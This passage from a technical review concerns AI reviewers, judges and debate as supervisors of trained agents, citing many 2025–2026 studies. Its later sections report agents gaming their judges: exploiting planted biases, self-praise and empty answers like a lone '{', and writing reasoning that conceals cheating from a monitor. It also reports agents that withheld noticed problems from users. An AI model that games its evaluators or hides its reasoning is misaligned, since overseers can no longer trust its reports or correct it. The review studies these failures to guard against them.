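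Debate helped when two conditions held. First, the critic had to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the two unsuccessful pairings, they were about equally good at this, so the critic had nothing useful to add. All the critics were better at checking answers than at producing them, so that alone was not enough. Second, the judge had to test the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. The gpt-oss-20B judge tested claims much less often once a critic had spoken.

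These conditions are only a plausible hypothesis, because the experiment tested just five pairings. In every pairing, either both conditions held or neither did, so the experiment cannot show whether both are necessary. The three successful pairings also used the most capable models.

Elasky and colleagues tested whether debate's gain came from extra computation by giving the judge a second author's argument instead of a critique. On programming problems, the judge still did worse than with debate. They also removed the second round, in which the author and the critic respond to each other. The judge reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time on the pairings where debate helped, and its macro-F1 did not measurably change. One independent critique thus provided most of the benefit with less computation. Kenton and colleagues likewise found that a reply helped only a weakened judge.

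#### Human and AI judges

People may benefit more from a debate than weaker models do, though the evidence is limited. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements about little-known scientific and technical topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each copy defended its assigned statement, true or false, in three turns of up to 100 words. The judges chose a statement before and after reading the debate. People made 507 decisions across all the study's conditions.

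| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after | Significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Consultancy did not help people, whose accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. When small groups of people voted after the debate, with votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Debate did not significantly improve the accuracy of AI judges, however their judgments were combined.

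The comparison between people and models is less clear than the title suggests. Most of the AI judges already knew the answers, so debate could lower their accuracy much more than raise it. The researchers also chose the human judges so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. In another condition, they told the models to hold true or false beliefs in similar proportions. Debate then raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 53.8% to 60.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 50.3% to 60.1%, but did not help Claude Sonnet 4.

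The human result is modest. The percentages match 92 people making 38 correct choices at first and 53 at the end. People clearly improved, but 57.6% on 92 choices has a margin of error of about 10 points, so their final choices may have been little better than guessing between two statements.

Making an agent argue an assigned position can do much more harm when the judge knows no more than the critic. *Evaluating Multi-Agent LLM Architectures for Rare Disease Diagnosis* (Almasoud, 2026) used GPT-5.1 in every role on 302 cases. A single agent scored 48.5%, with half credit for a closely related disease. In a debate whose critic had to find contradictory evidence however strong the diagnosis was, the score fell to 27.3%. The right diagnosis came up in 44.0% of these debates, but the judge often rejected it. Three agents that narrowed down the possible diagnoses in turn scored 50.0%, too close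 to the single agent's score to show a difference. A hospital chief should therefore be free to approve a diagnosis rather than required to argue against it.

### Matching the method to the situation

What matters most is whether the training tasks have true answers. If they do, developers should use them as the reward, since even a successful debate only approached the accuracy that true answers gave. Critiques can then help on tasks that the agent keeps failing. Self-critique, as in ICRL, is a sensible starting point because it needs no second model. A separate chief is worthwhile if it reviews the agent's work better than the agent's own model does when both have the same information.

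Developers often have true answers for only a few hundred tasks, which are best kept for testing reviewers. They can have the agent's model, a possible chief and a possible judge mark the same set of answers to these tasks, then compare how many errors each one finds and how many right answers it rejects. If there are enough true answers to train on as well, it is probably easier to train a reviewer to give the verdict itself than to persuade a judge. Kenton and colleagues trained their critic to do both, and it learned to classify solutions well but improved only slowly at convincing the judge of the truth.

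When no true answers exist, the choice depends on whether an available reviewer judges the work better than the agent does. If so, the reviewer can act as chief directly, and a debate would add work for little benefit. Debate is meant for cases where the agent judges the work better than every trusted reviewer. It uses the agent's own ability to find faults, while a weaker model or a person makes the decision.

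| Situation | First method to try | Main extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| True answers for the training tasks | Reward from true answers, with self-critique after failures | A critique and a new attempt for each failure |
| True answers, and a chief that reviews better than the agent | Reward from true answers, with the chief's critiques | Calls to a second model, and possibly its training |
| No true answers, but requirements that are easy to check | Self-critique in a fresh conversation | One or two more calls per task |
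| No true answers, and a reliable stronger reviewer | Chief | Calls to the stronger model, and regular checks of its verdicts |
| No true answers, and an agent stronger than any trusted reviewer | Debate with one short critique | Training a critic, slower learning, and a judge's votes on every answer |
| No true answers, and a critic no better than the judge | Human labels | Experts' time |

Kenton and colleagues shared one set of weights between the generator and the critic because separate weights would double the memory needed, although sharing may let the two roles interfere with each other's learning. Their judge voted eight times on every answer, as did the judge that worked alone, so the extra computation comes from using a judge at all rather than from debate.

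Self-critique is the first thing to try for a system like MAP, which has recorded answers and uses one model as both chief and agent. The choice is less clear for the refund agent. In a simulated shop, software can check whether each refund was correct, so developers can reward correct refunds and use self-critique on the failures. With real customers there may be no such check, which is a reason to use a chief with access to the order records.

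## When the chief is wrong and the agents follow it

Even a chief that can read the shop's order records will sometimes misjudge a refund. If the chief objects to a refund that the customer was owed, the agent may learn in training to refuse such refunds, and if the chief approves one that broke the policy, the agent may learn to grant such refunds. This can happen even if the agent never tries to exploit the chief.

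*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a real case from a contract-review system. A bug in the software that loaded the reference answers had marked a non-compliant contract as compliant. The agent correctly reported that the contract lacked required tax clauses, but the judge relied on the reference answers and counted the report as a mistake. Another model then deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions, which raised the agent's score but made its work worse. This system rewrites prompts rather than weights, but a wrong judgement could do the same damage through fine-tuning.

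### Objections to correct work

False objections can be common. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) gave 12 language models 114 hardware designs to review, each in a correct version and a buggy one. The models saw one version at a time, with the specification, and had to decide whether the code was correct. Across 1,368 reviews of correct versions and 1,368 of buggy ones, they rejected correct code 325 times and approved buggy code 59 times. The table shows six of the models.

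| Reviewer | Correct code rejected | Buggy code approved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 13.2% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 14.9% | 1.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.9% | 3.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.2% | 26.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% | 1.8% |

Half of the code in this benchmark was buggy. Suppose instead that an agent writes 1,000 modules and 900 of them are correct. A chief with gpt-oss-120b's error rates would object to 98 of the 100 buggy modules and 134 of the 900 correct ones, so more than half of its objections would be false. The share of false objections grows as the agent improves, even if the chief's error rates stay the same.

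Some rejections came from misreading the rules of the hardware language, and others from requirements that were not in the specification. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) lists similar invented requirements in reviews of ordinary software, along with imagined off-by-one errors. A chief handling refunds might likewise insist on the original packaging when the shop's policy never mentions it. If the chief has to quote the clause behind each objection, software can check that the clause exists. But strict filters also block good objections. In Su and Su's arithmetic experiment, 7 of the 76 wrong solutions received feedback under the scoped list, compared with 31 under the full list.

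It also helps to have the chief write its reasons before its verdict. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 70% to 86% when Mahmud put the reasons first and told the model to trace the code step by step. In a further test on three models, changing only the order raised accuracy by 8 points on average. Telling the models to trace the code didn't help if the verdict still came first. A majority vote over five reviews by one model didn't help either, because all five agreed on more than 90% of the code.

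A chief has to explain faults and suggest corrections, which seems to make models more critical. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), six models rejected 10.6% of correct programs when they gave only a verdict, 14.0% when they also explained it, and 16.0% when they added a fix. Developers should therefore measure how often the chief objects to correct work, using the same prompt it will have in training.

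*Learning from Supervision with Semantic and Episodic Memory* (2025) reports that chiefs (called "critics" in the paper) sometimes kept their own wrong view even after seeing the correct answer. Requiring them to restate that answer as part of a structured critique reduced this.

### Errors the chief misses

On medical images, models tend to make the opposite mistake and approve wrong answers. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six open models answer questions about medical images and then judge their own answers in a fresh conversation. The models approved 71.0% of their wrong answers. *Verification Mirage* also tested a loop in which each verdict and its explanation became feedback for the next attempt. After five rounds, between 67% and 96% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, were still wrong and approved by the model. At most 5.9% had become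 right.

Errors get harder to spot as agents improve. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that weak models often make surface errors, such as contradicting themselves, that give a reviewer an easy reason to reject their work. It found fewer such errors in stronger models. Tests with planted errors can also make a chief look better than it is. On 42 hardware designs, Mahmud's reviewers missed 28 of 504 bugs written by language models but only 9 of 504 artificial ones. Testing a chief on its own agents' mistakes is safer.

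Jin and colleagues reduced the number of missed errors by making the model find specific evidence. Their method, MirageCheck, reviews each approved answer in three steps:

1. The model answers the question again without seeing the original answer. It then turns the disagreement between the two answers into a question about one visible detail, such as which lung contains a shadow.
2. In a fresh conversation, the model examines the image for that detail without seeing either answer.
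3. The model compares this observation with both answers, shown in random order. The original answer keeps its approval only if the observation supports it.

MirageCheck lowered the approval rate for wrong answers by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best method that judged the image without seeing the proposed answer. Answering the question again is a weak check by itself, because the models repeated their original mistake 79.0% of the time. A preliminary version of the evidence check withdrew 23.9% of the mistaken approvals but also 12.1% of the correct ones.

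### Errors the chief shares with its agents

Models are especially likely to approve their own mistakes. Jin and colleagues had each of six models judge wrong answers from all six. A model's odds of approving a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own. This is a concern for MAP because its chief and agents all run on LLaMA-3-8B. If that model tends to overlook small nodules in a long report, the chief may approve a diagnosis that ignores one.

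A different model may still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between models that share a developer or base architecture, and between more accurate models. In one set of results from that study, cited in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports 87% for legal questions. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3% on those questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

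Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim:

$$\text{share accepted by both} = uv + \rho\sqrt{uv(1-u)(1-v)}$$

Here *u* and *v* are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and only *uv* remains. Suppose an agent accepts 20% of false claims, and its developers are considering three chiefs.

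| Chief | False claims it accepts | ρ | Accepted by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family as the agent, equally accurate | 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Different family, equally accurate | 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| Same family, more accurate | 10% | 0.36 | 6.3% |

The accuracy rates are invented, but the correlations are averages that Gorbett and colleagues measured within and across families of open models. Their simple classifiers read each model's internal activity instead of its written answers. In their data, pairing models from different families lowered joint acceptance only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A chief's accuracy therefore seems to matter more than its family. Both models in this test judged fixed claims, but a chief reads work the agent wrote, so the chief's and agent's errors may overlap more.

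Developers can find some shared errors without labels by asking the chief and an agent about a claim and its opposite, such as "the customer asked within 30 days of delivery" and "the customer asked more than 30 days after delivery". If both models accept both claims, they share an error. This check misses cases where both models accept only the false claim.

Other experiments more clearly favour a chief from a different family. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) compared 37 models on nine benchmarks in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* and found that reviews helped most when the reviewer came from another family and least when a model reviewed itself. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, two reviews by the agent's own model found 42.7% of planted errors, and replacing one of them with a review by a different model raised this to 56.7%. Two reviews by the different model did about as well as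 the mixed pair, so the advantage may come from that model's ability.

In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, Tanveer (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solve 100 olympiad problems and showed the same solutions to three reviewers. Flash-Lite then revised each rejected solution once.

| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Repaired | Corrupted | Right after |
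|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | | | 52 |
| Same model | 41 of 48 | 18 of 52 | 9 | 3 | 58 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27 of 48 | 1 of 52 | 12 | 0 | 64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 of 48 | 0 of 52 | 0 | 0 | 52 |

Here the model was too harsh on its own work, unlike the models that judged medical images. The difference between 58 and 64 could be due to chance. 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews were unusable and counted as approvals, which makes the model look less critical than it was.

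The agent kept its answer after 15 of the 18 false objections from the same-model reviewer. The three answers it changed all became wrong. An agent trained to follow its chief could lose this resistance to false objections.

### Agents that give up right answers

*ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains models to correct wrong answers after criticism without giving up right ones. A model answers a science question, receives a message about its answer, and answers again. A judge marks both answers, and the reward depends on how they compare.

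| Before criticism | After criticism | Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Correction | +1.0 |
| Right | Right | Right answer kept | +0.6 |
| Right | Wrong | Surrender ("sycophancy" in the paper) | −1.0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Still wrong | −0.1 |

The message contains no information about the problem. The software picks at random whether it disputes the answer, asks the model to check it, or agrees with it, so the model can't tell from the tone whether to change its answer. Training then uses the rewards as GRPO does.

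An invented example shows why the reward distinguishes four outcomes. Two models each answer 100 questions and get 60 right. After criticism, model A makes 12 corrections and 10 surrenders, while model B makes 2 corrections and no surrenders. Both finish with 62 right answers, so a reward based only on final accuracy would score them equally, even though model A gave up 10 correct answers.

| | Model A | Model B |
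|---|---|---|
| Corrections | 12 | 2 |
| Right answers kept | 50 | 60 |
| Surrenders | 10 | 0 |
| Still wrong | 28 | 38 |
| Right after criticism | 62 | 62 |
| Average reward for a right final answer | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Average ReCrit reward | 0.29 | 0.34 |

A reward based only on the final answer scores the two models equally. ReCrit gives model B a higher score because a surrender lowers the reward by 1.6, from +0.6 to −1.0, while a correction raises it by only 1.1.

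The researchers tested Qwen3.5-4B on chemistry, biology and earth science. These figures are averages over the three benchmarks, as percentages of all questions.

| Training | Right before | Corrections | Surrenders | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.2 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 38.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 40.1 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 39.1 |
| DPO | 40.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 40.4 |
| GRPO | 41.1 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 40.5 |
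| Critique-GRPO | 39.0 | 4.8 | 2.1 | 41.7 |
| ReCrit | 37.9 | 19.1 | 5.5 | 51.5 |

ReCrit raised accuracy after criticism by 13.3 points, far more than any other method. But the trained model also gave up about one right answer in seven, compared with one in 28 for the untrained model.

Much of this increase seems to come from adding a separate model that reads the question and the answers from the exchange and then chooses the final answer. The researchers measured the effect of this addition with the larger Qwen3.5-9B.

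| Version | Corrections | Surrenders | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 2.8 | 2.7 | 45.4 |
| Reward for the final answer | 3.9 | 3.7 | 45.0 |
| ReCrit without the module | 8.1 | 1.7 | 53.0 |
| Full ReCrit | 13.5 | 4.6 | 55.6 |

Without the module, corrections nearly tripled and surrenders fell, which is what the reward was designed to achieve. Developers who especially want to protect right answers may prefer to leave the module out. The size of the penalty for staying wrong also matters. A penalty of 0.1 produced more corrections than no penalty, but 0.4 produced fewer corrections and more surrenders.

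#### Specific but wrong advice

Because ReCrit used stock messages, its results don't show how an agent would respond to a chief that gives a plausible false reason. *Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions* (Liu, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested specific suggestions in a simulated clinic with five agents, all running on GPT-4.1. A doctor agent questions a patient agent for ten turns, can order tests from a third agent, and can then consult a specialist agent for up to five turns. The fifth agent plays a human adviser who knows the right diagnosis and suggests a correct or incorrect specialty and type of disease, such as dermatology and skin cysts.

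The researchers first ran 214 cases without suggestions to find unstable turns, where the doctor's leading diagnosis changed sharply. They then inserted suggestions at those turns.

| Suggestion | Right diagnosis |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Correct | 56% |
| Correct, with reasons | 60% |
| Incorrect | 48% |
| Incorrect, with reasons | 48% |

The doctor agent gained more from correct suggestions than it lost from incorrect ones, and giving false reasons for the incorrect ones did no further harm. These differences are uncertain because all five percentages are consistent with a set of only 50 cases, in which one diagnosis would change accuracy by 2 points. In another test on 25 cases, incorrect suggestions without reasons lowered accuracy from 60% to 32% when given during the conversation with the patient, and to 40% when given during the consultation with the specialist. The paper also claims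 that correct suggestions improved accuracy by up to 40%, but this relies on a baseline of 19%, which is impossible with 25 cases because each case counts for 4 points.

Correct suggestions had a drawback as well. The doctor agent tended to settle on a diagnosis sooner, sometimes without consulting the specialist.

Stronger models also follow bad advice. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) added plausible but wrong user suggestions to tasks from six benchmarks. On customer service tasks, Gemini 3.5 Flash's score fell from 85.6 to 53.8 and Claude Opus 4.8's from 89.2 to 79.2. The agents usually noticed the problem in their private reasoning, but the three Gemini models then failed to tell the user in 23% to 34% of cases. A general warning about misleading suggestions reduced Gemini 3.5 Flash's relative loss on the customer service tasks from 37% to 20%. Agents may respond differently to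 a chief than to a user.

#### Letting the agent reject criticism

Telling an agent to stand firm makes it reject valid criticism too. In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, Bui (2026) instead has the agent write down its main claims, with its evidence and confidence for each, before it reads any criticism. If someone then makes a vague complaint about a claim the agent is confident in, the agent keeps its work and asks which case failed. If the complaint is specific, the agent checks it and revises the work only if it finds an error.

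In one test of code review, mistaken complaints led five Gemini models to break 8.9% to 28.4% of the requirements that their code had met. With the written record, the rate was 0.2% or less. The record helped little when the models wrote it after reading the complaint. On difficult exam questions, the record reduced the rate from 70.2% to 14.9% for the weakest model but only from 7.5% to 6.2% for the strongest.

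An agent can also check criticism against the original task. In *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026), a model wrote a rubric from the task's files after receiving misleading feedback. It ignored a demand for the wrong file format and a made-up figure in one case, but accepted a reversed ranking as a criterion in another.

A revision needs checking even when the criticism is valid. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found that after a model correctly identified an error, its replacement answer was wrong in 53% to 94% of cases, depending on the model and task. Without a check, many of these wrong answers could become training examples.

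### Testing the chief on new cases

Developers often adjust a chief's prompt until the chief agrees with human labels, but agreement on the cases used for tuning can be misleading. Wahi tuned the prompt of a code-quality judge on 15 software directories until the judge matched human experts' scores 80% of the time. On the full set of 54 directories, the same prompt matched the reference scores only 51.9% of the time. If the full set includes the original 15, as seems likely, agreement on the other 39 was about 41%.

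Overfitting is probably not the whole explanation. With 15 directories, the 80% figure has a margin of error of about 20 points. The labels also differed, because people scored 15 of the directories and a language model calibrated to their scores labelled the other 39. Four rounds of changes to the judge's instructions did not improve agreement on the full set. Asking the judge for reasons before the score then raised agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%, or five more directories, which is consistent with Mahmud's results.

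Errors in the labels can also make a valid objection look false. In *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026), a numerical check flagged 41 formal translations of mathematical statements that a dataset had labelled correct. Experts found defects in all 41. Developers should therefore have a sample of apparently false objections reviewed before they retrain a chief to avoid them.

When ordinary software can check a rule, its result should overrule the chief. In Wahi's system, an automatic rejection always overrides a model's approval. Over about 50 rounds of prompt changes, the automatic checks rejected or reversed 13, six of them because the agent's pass rate had fallen. Adding more reviewers does not replace such checks. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes how more than 80 agents, including some assigned to argue against the finding, agreed that the OpenSSL software had a security flaw that did not exist.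 A single practical test disproved the finding. In the refund case, software can count the 48 days between delivery and the customer's request, leaving the chief to handle questions that need judgement.

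## How trained agents learn to exploit the chief

Some questions about a refund need judgement, such as whether the agent treated the customer fairly and explained the decision clearly. If developers use the chief's score on such questions as a reward, training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score, including behaviour the chief overrates. The agent therefore learns to exploit the chief's errors, even if it doesn't intend to deceive.

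### Score, quality and bias

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a judge's score *J* as the sum of three parts:

$$J = Q + B + \varepsilon$$

*Q* is the true quality of the answer, *B* is the judge's bias (credit for features that don't make the answer better), and ε is random noise. Suppose a chief tends to score refund agents higher when they write "I have carefully reviewed our policy". Then *B* is larger for answers with this sentence, whether or not the agent opened the policy.

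GRPO compares several answers to the same task, so only differences from the group's average matter:

$$J_i - \bar{J} = (Q_i - \bar{Q}) + (B_i - \bar{B}) + (\varepsilon_i - \bar{\varepsilon})$$

A bias that adds the same amount to every answer's score cancels out here, as the MAPPA coach's preference for regression tasks would. Noise favours a different answer each time, so it slows training without pushing it in a particular direction. But a bias towards answers containing a particular sentence pushes training towards that sentence in every group where only some answers contain it. If the agent fails a task every time, its answers may hardly differ in quality, and the bias can determine which of them training reinforces.

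Reward hacking occurs when the bias term keeps growing while true quality stays level or falls. The figures in this invented example are averages over many answers, so the noise is close to zero.

| Training step | True quality | Bias | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 5 | 55 |
| 100 | 60 | 8 | 68 |
| 200 | 61 | 19 | 80 |
| 300 | 54 | 36 | 90 |

In the first 100 steps, the score rises by 13 points, 10 of which reflect real improvement in quality. In the last 100, the score rises by 10 points while quality falls by 7. Developers who see only the score would keep the agent from step 300, although the one from step 200 is better. A gold check would reveal the problem. The warning sign is a score that keeps rising after the gold check result stops rising. A gap between the two is not enough, because a lenient judge overrates answers from the start.

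### Planting a bias in the judge

A real judge has several unknown biases, and nobody can observe them separately from quality. In June 2026, Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by building a known bias into a test environment called CHERRL. One copy of Qwen3.5-27B scored each answer against a rubric. A second copy returned 1 if the answer contained a single irrelevant feature and 0 if not. The reward was the first score plus half of the second. They used this reward to train Qwen3-4B on two kinds of task, following detailed instructions and answering health questions.

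The eight runs tested four features on each kind of task: particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a fixed format. The agent learned to exploit the bonus in six of the runs. The last column gives the trained agent's score on a separate benchmark for the same kind of task.

| Task | Feature that earned a bonus | Odds ratio early in training | Step at which hacking began | Benchmark score |
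|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | None | | | 33.3 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| Health | None | | | 47.4 |
| Health | Phrases of blessing | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |

The untrained agent scored 31.7 on the instruction task and 42.8 on the health task. All three hacked agents in the instruction task therefore ended up worse than before training, as did the health-task agent that learned to praise itself.

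The odds ratio compares how common a feature was in good and poor answers during the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers. Within each task, the agent sooner exploited features with a higher ratio, likely because training for quality also made those features more common, so the agent received the bonus more often. This pattern is based on only six runs. The researchers suspect that in the two runs without hacking, the agent produced the feature too rarely to discover that it triggered the bonus.

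Once hacking began, it seems to have spread faster when the agent could produce the feature more easily. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced the fixed format in 66% of attempts and the other features in at least 95%. The fixed format was the only exploit that spread slowly.

Some of the hacked agents did about as well as before training on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark where a language model compares pairs of answers. The agent that learned to praise itself on instruction tasks scored 10.5, up from 10.3. Wang and colleagues suspect that the evaluating model rated the same features highly as the chief did. A gold check that relies on a language model can therefore fail if that model shares the chief's biases.

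### Whether a stronger judge helps

CHERRL's bonus for one exact feature is simpler than the faults of an ordinary judge. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, October 2026) tested unmodified judges on school mathematics, using agents with 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters. The judge saw the problem and the agent's solution, but not the right answer, and the reward was the judge's confidence that the solution was correct.

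Average accuracy on 200 held-out problems never rose by more than 4 points in any of the 12 pairings of agent and judge. The judge's acceptance of the same answers rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it. The table gives percentages for the 0.5B agent with seven judges. The last column compares the start of training with steps 101 to 150 on training problems.

| Judge | Agent's accuracy, start → step 150 | Answers accepted, start → step 150 | Wrong answers accepted, start → late |
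|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 33 → 9 | 68 → 100 | 45 → 99 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 33 → 25 | 57 → 91 | 27 → 86 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33 → 33 | 47 → 58 | 16 → 47 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 33 → 11 | 60 → 91 | 45 → 91 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33 → 30 | 60 → 88 | 28 → 76 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 33 → 2 | 62 → 100 | 43 → 99 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 33 → 21 | 59 → 94 | 27 → 89 |

The smallest OLMo judge ended up accepting nearly every answer from an agent that was right 2% of the time. Within each family, the larger judge was harder to exploit, but size alone did not prevent exploitation. The three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended up accepting 47%, 76% and 89% of wrong answers.

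Wang also trained both agents with rewards based on the true answers. The 1.5B agent's accuracy rose 5.4 points, so the judges were the reason it stayed flat when they provided the reward. The 0.5B agent's accuracy rose only 2.2 points, which could be chance, so that agent may have been unable to improve in such short training under any reward. But its accuracy fell steeply under the weaker judges and hardly changed with the true answers, which is evidence that training under those judges harmed it.

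Most of the wrong solutions that the 7B judge accepted were fluent but contained an ordinary mistake. In one, the 1.5B agent correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41, an error a calculator would have caught.

#### The judge's ability or its lead over the agent

Wang compared a 0.5B agent under a 3B judge with a 1.5B agent under a 7B judge. The 3B judge had the larger advantage over its agent, both in relative size and in measured skill, but its rate of rejecting wrong answers fell to half the starting value after about 26 steps, compared with about 90 for the 7B judge. A second comparison of this kind gave a similar result. Kenton and colleagues had argued that this kind of hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the agent. If the gap between them determined how quickly hacking develops, the 3B judge's rejection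 rate should have fallen more slowly.

Across the 12 pairings, judges that were better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones at the start ended up less deeply fooled (correlation −0.69). This suggests choosing the most accurate judge available over one that is merely stronger than the agent, but 12 pairings are too few to show statistically whether the judge's accuracy or its advantage over the agent explains the result. Only one judge was smaller than its agent, and it could solve the problems about as well as the agent could, so the experiment provides little evidence about a chief that is clearly weaker than the agents it supervises.

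### Predicting which flaws an agent will find

A judge may have dozens of flaws, and an agent may exploit only one or two. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, showed in November 2026 that developers can sometimes predict the first one before training. Training can reinforce a flaw only if the agent produces it and the judge accepts it, so they multiplied the two rates. They call the result exposure. With 256 answers per training step, it is

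$$\text{exposure} = 256 \times p \times f$$

where *p* is the share of the agent's answers that show the flaw and *f* is how often the judge accepts it. Suppose a judge accepts one kind of bad answer 90% of the time, but the agent writes it only 0.3% of the time. The exposure is 0.7 rewarded answers per step. A second kind fools the judge only 40% of the time, but makes up 4% of the agent's answers, for an exposure of 4.1. Training rewards the second kind about six times as often, so the agent should exploit it first.

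Lyu and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems with judges that could see the right answer. They used 14 kinds of empty answer known to fool such judges, including a lone "{", the words "Thought process:" and a bare claim that the answer is correct. The agent, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, wrote these on its own in only 19 of about 175,000 answers, so they first fine-tuned it on examples that contained each kind at a rate of 0.3%, 1.2% or 4%.

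An agent exploited a flaw in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first flaw exploited was the one with the highest exposure. It was also the flaw the judge accepted most often in 6 of those runs, and the flaw the agent produced most often in 2. In six further runs, the researchers planted just two kinds of empty answer, chosen so that the kind with higher exposure had either a lower acceptance rate or a lower production rate. Exposure gave the right prediction in all six.

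#### Accuracy, patches and hard problems

A judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to how well it resisted exploitation. One judge marked ordinary answers with 97.9% accuracy, and agents exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The model it was built from was less accurate, at 93.3%, but agents exploited it in only one run of three. The more accurate judge accepted a lone "{" on 63% of problems, while the other did so on 13%. A chief that agrees well with human labels can likewise have a flaw that the labeled examples don't reveal.

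Blocking a single flaw did not help much. In two runs, the researchers used software to reject the kind of answer that the agent had exploited first. The agent switched to exploiting another kind, only 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 in the other.

All the exploitation happened on hard problems. It occurred in 12 of 21 runs on problems that the original agent solved once or twice in eight attempts, and in none of 12 runs on easier ones. GRPO itself helps to explain this. In the version used here, which divides by the standard deviation, an accepted answer in a group of eight receives

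$$A = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-m)}{8m}}$$

where *m* is the share of the group that the judge accepts. If it accepts 20% of answers, as was typical on the hard problems, each accepted answer gets about 1.9. If it accepts 64%, each gets about 0.7. An empty answer that fools the judge is therefore worth much more when honest attempts usually fail. Developers can reduce the risk by starting with tasks that the agent can often solve, though an agent has the most to learn from hard ones.

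Developers could apply the same calculation to a chief by running the untrained refund agent on tasks with known outcomes, sorting its mistakes by type, and having the chief score them. Mistakes that are both common and often accepted need fixing first. But the method covers only mistakes that developers have thought to look for, so a list of strings such as "{" would miss the fluent wrong solutions in Wang's experiment. It also predicts only the first exploit, and in some runs a second one later replaced it. Lyu and colleagues also did not observe these exploits arising naturally, since agents without the special fine-tuning exploited nothing within 300 steps.

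### Rewards that depend on the agent's reasoning

A chief such as MAP's reads an agent's written reasoning as well as its answers. Scoring the reasoning is risky because the agent can raise its score by changing what it writes instead of what it does.

In an invented example, an agent that does a task properly succeeds 60% of the time, for an average reward of 0.6. A shortcut always passes the check and earns a reward of 1, minus a penalty of 0.5 if the agent mentions the shortcut in its reasoning. The agent therefore gets the most reward by taking the shortcut without mentioning it.

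| Behaviour | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Proper work | 0.6 |
| Shortcut, mentioned | 0.5 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 1.0 |

The penalty makes an open shortcut less rewarding than proper work, as intended, but a hidden one pays better than either.

Agents have responded to such an incentive in practice. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) summarises an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor detected cheating by reading coding agents' reasoning. When the monitor's verdict became part of the reward, agents under strong training pressure kept cheating but wrote reasoning that concealed it. Vaid also cites a finding that agents can learn concealment even when only their final actions are penalised. Keeping the reasoning out of the reward therefore removes only one cause of concealment.

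#### Criticism as text

A written critique does not have to act as a penalty. Suppose the chief reads the refund agent's reasoning and writes that the agent relied on the customer's memory of the delivery date. The agent tries again, software confirms that the agent looked up the order and decided correctly, and developers fine-tune it on the new attempt. This procedure does not reward the agent for hiding its reasons. CAFT even trains the agent to state its mistakes.

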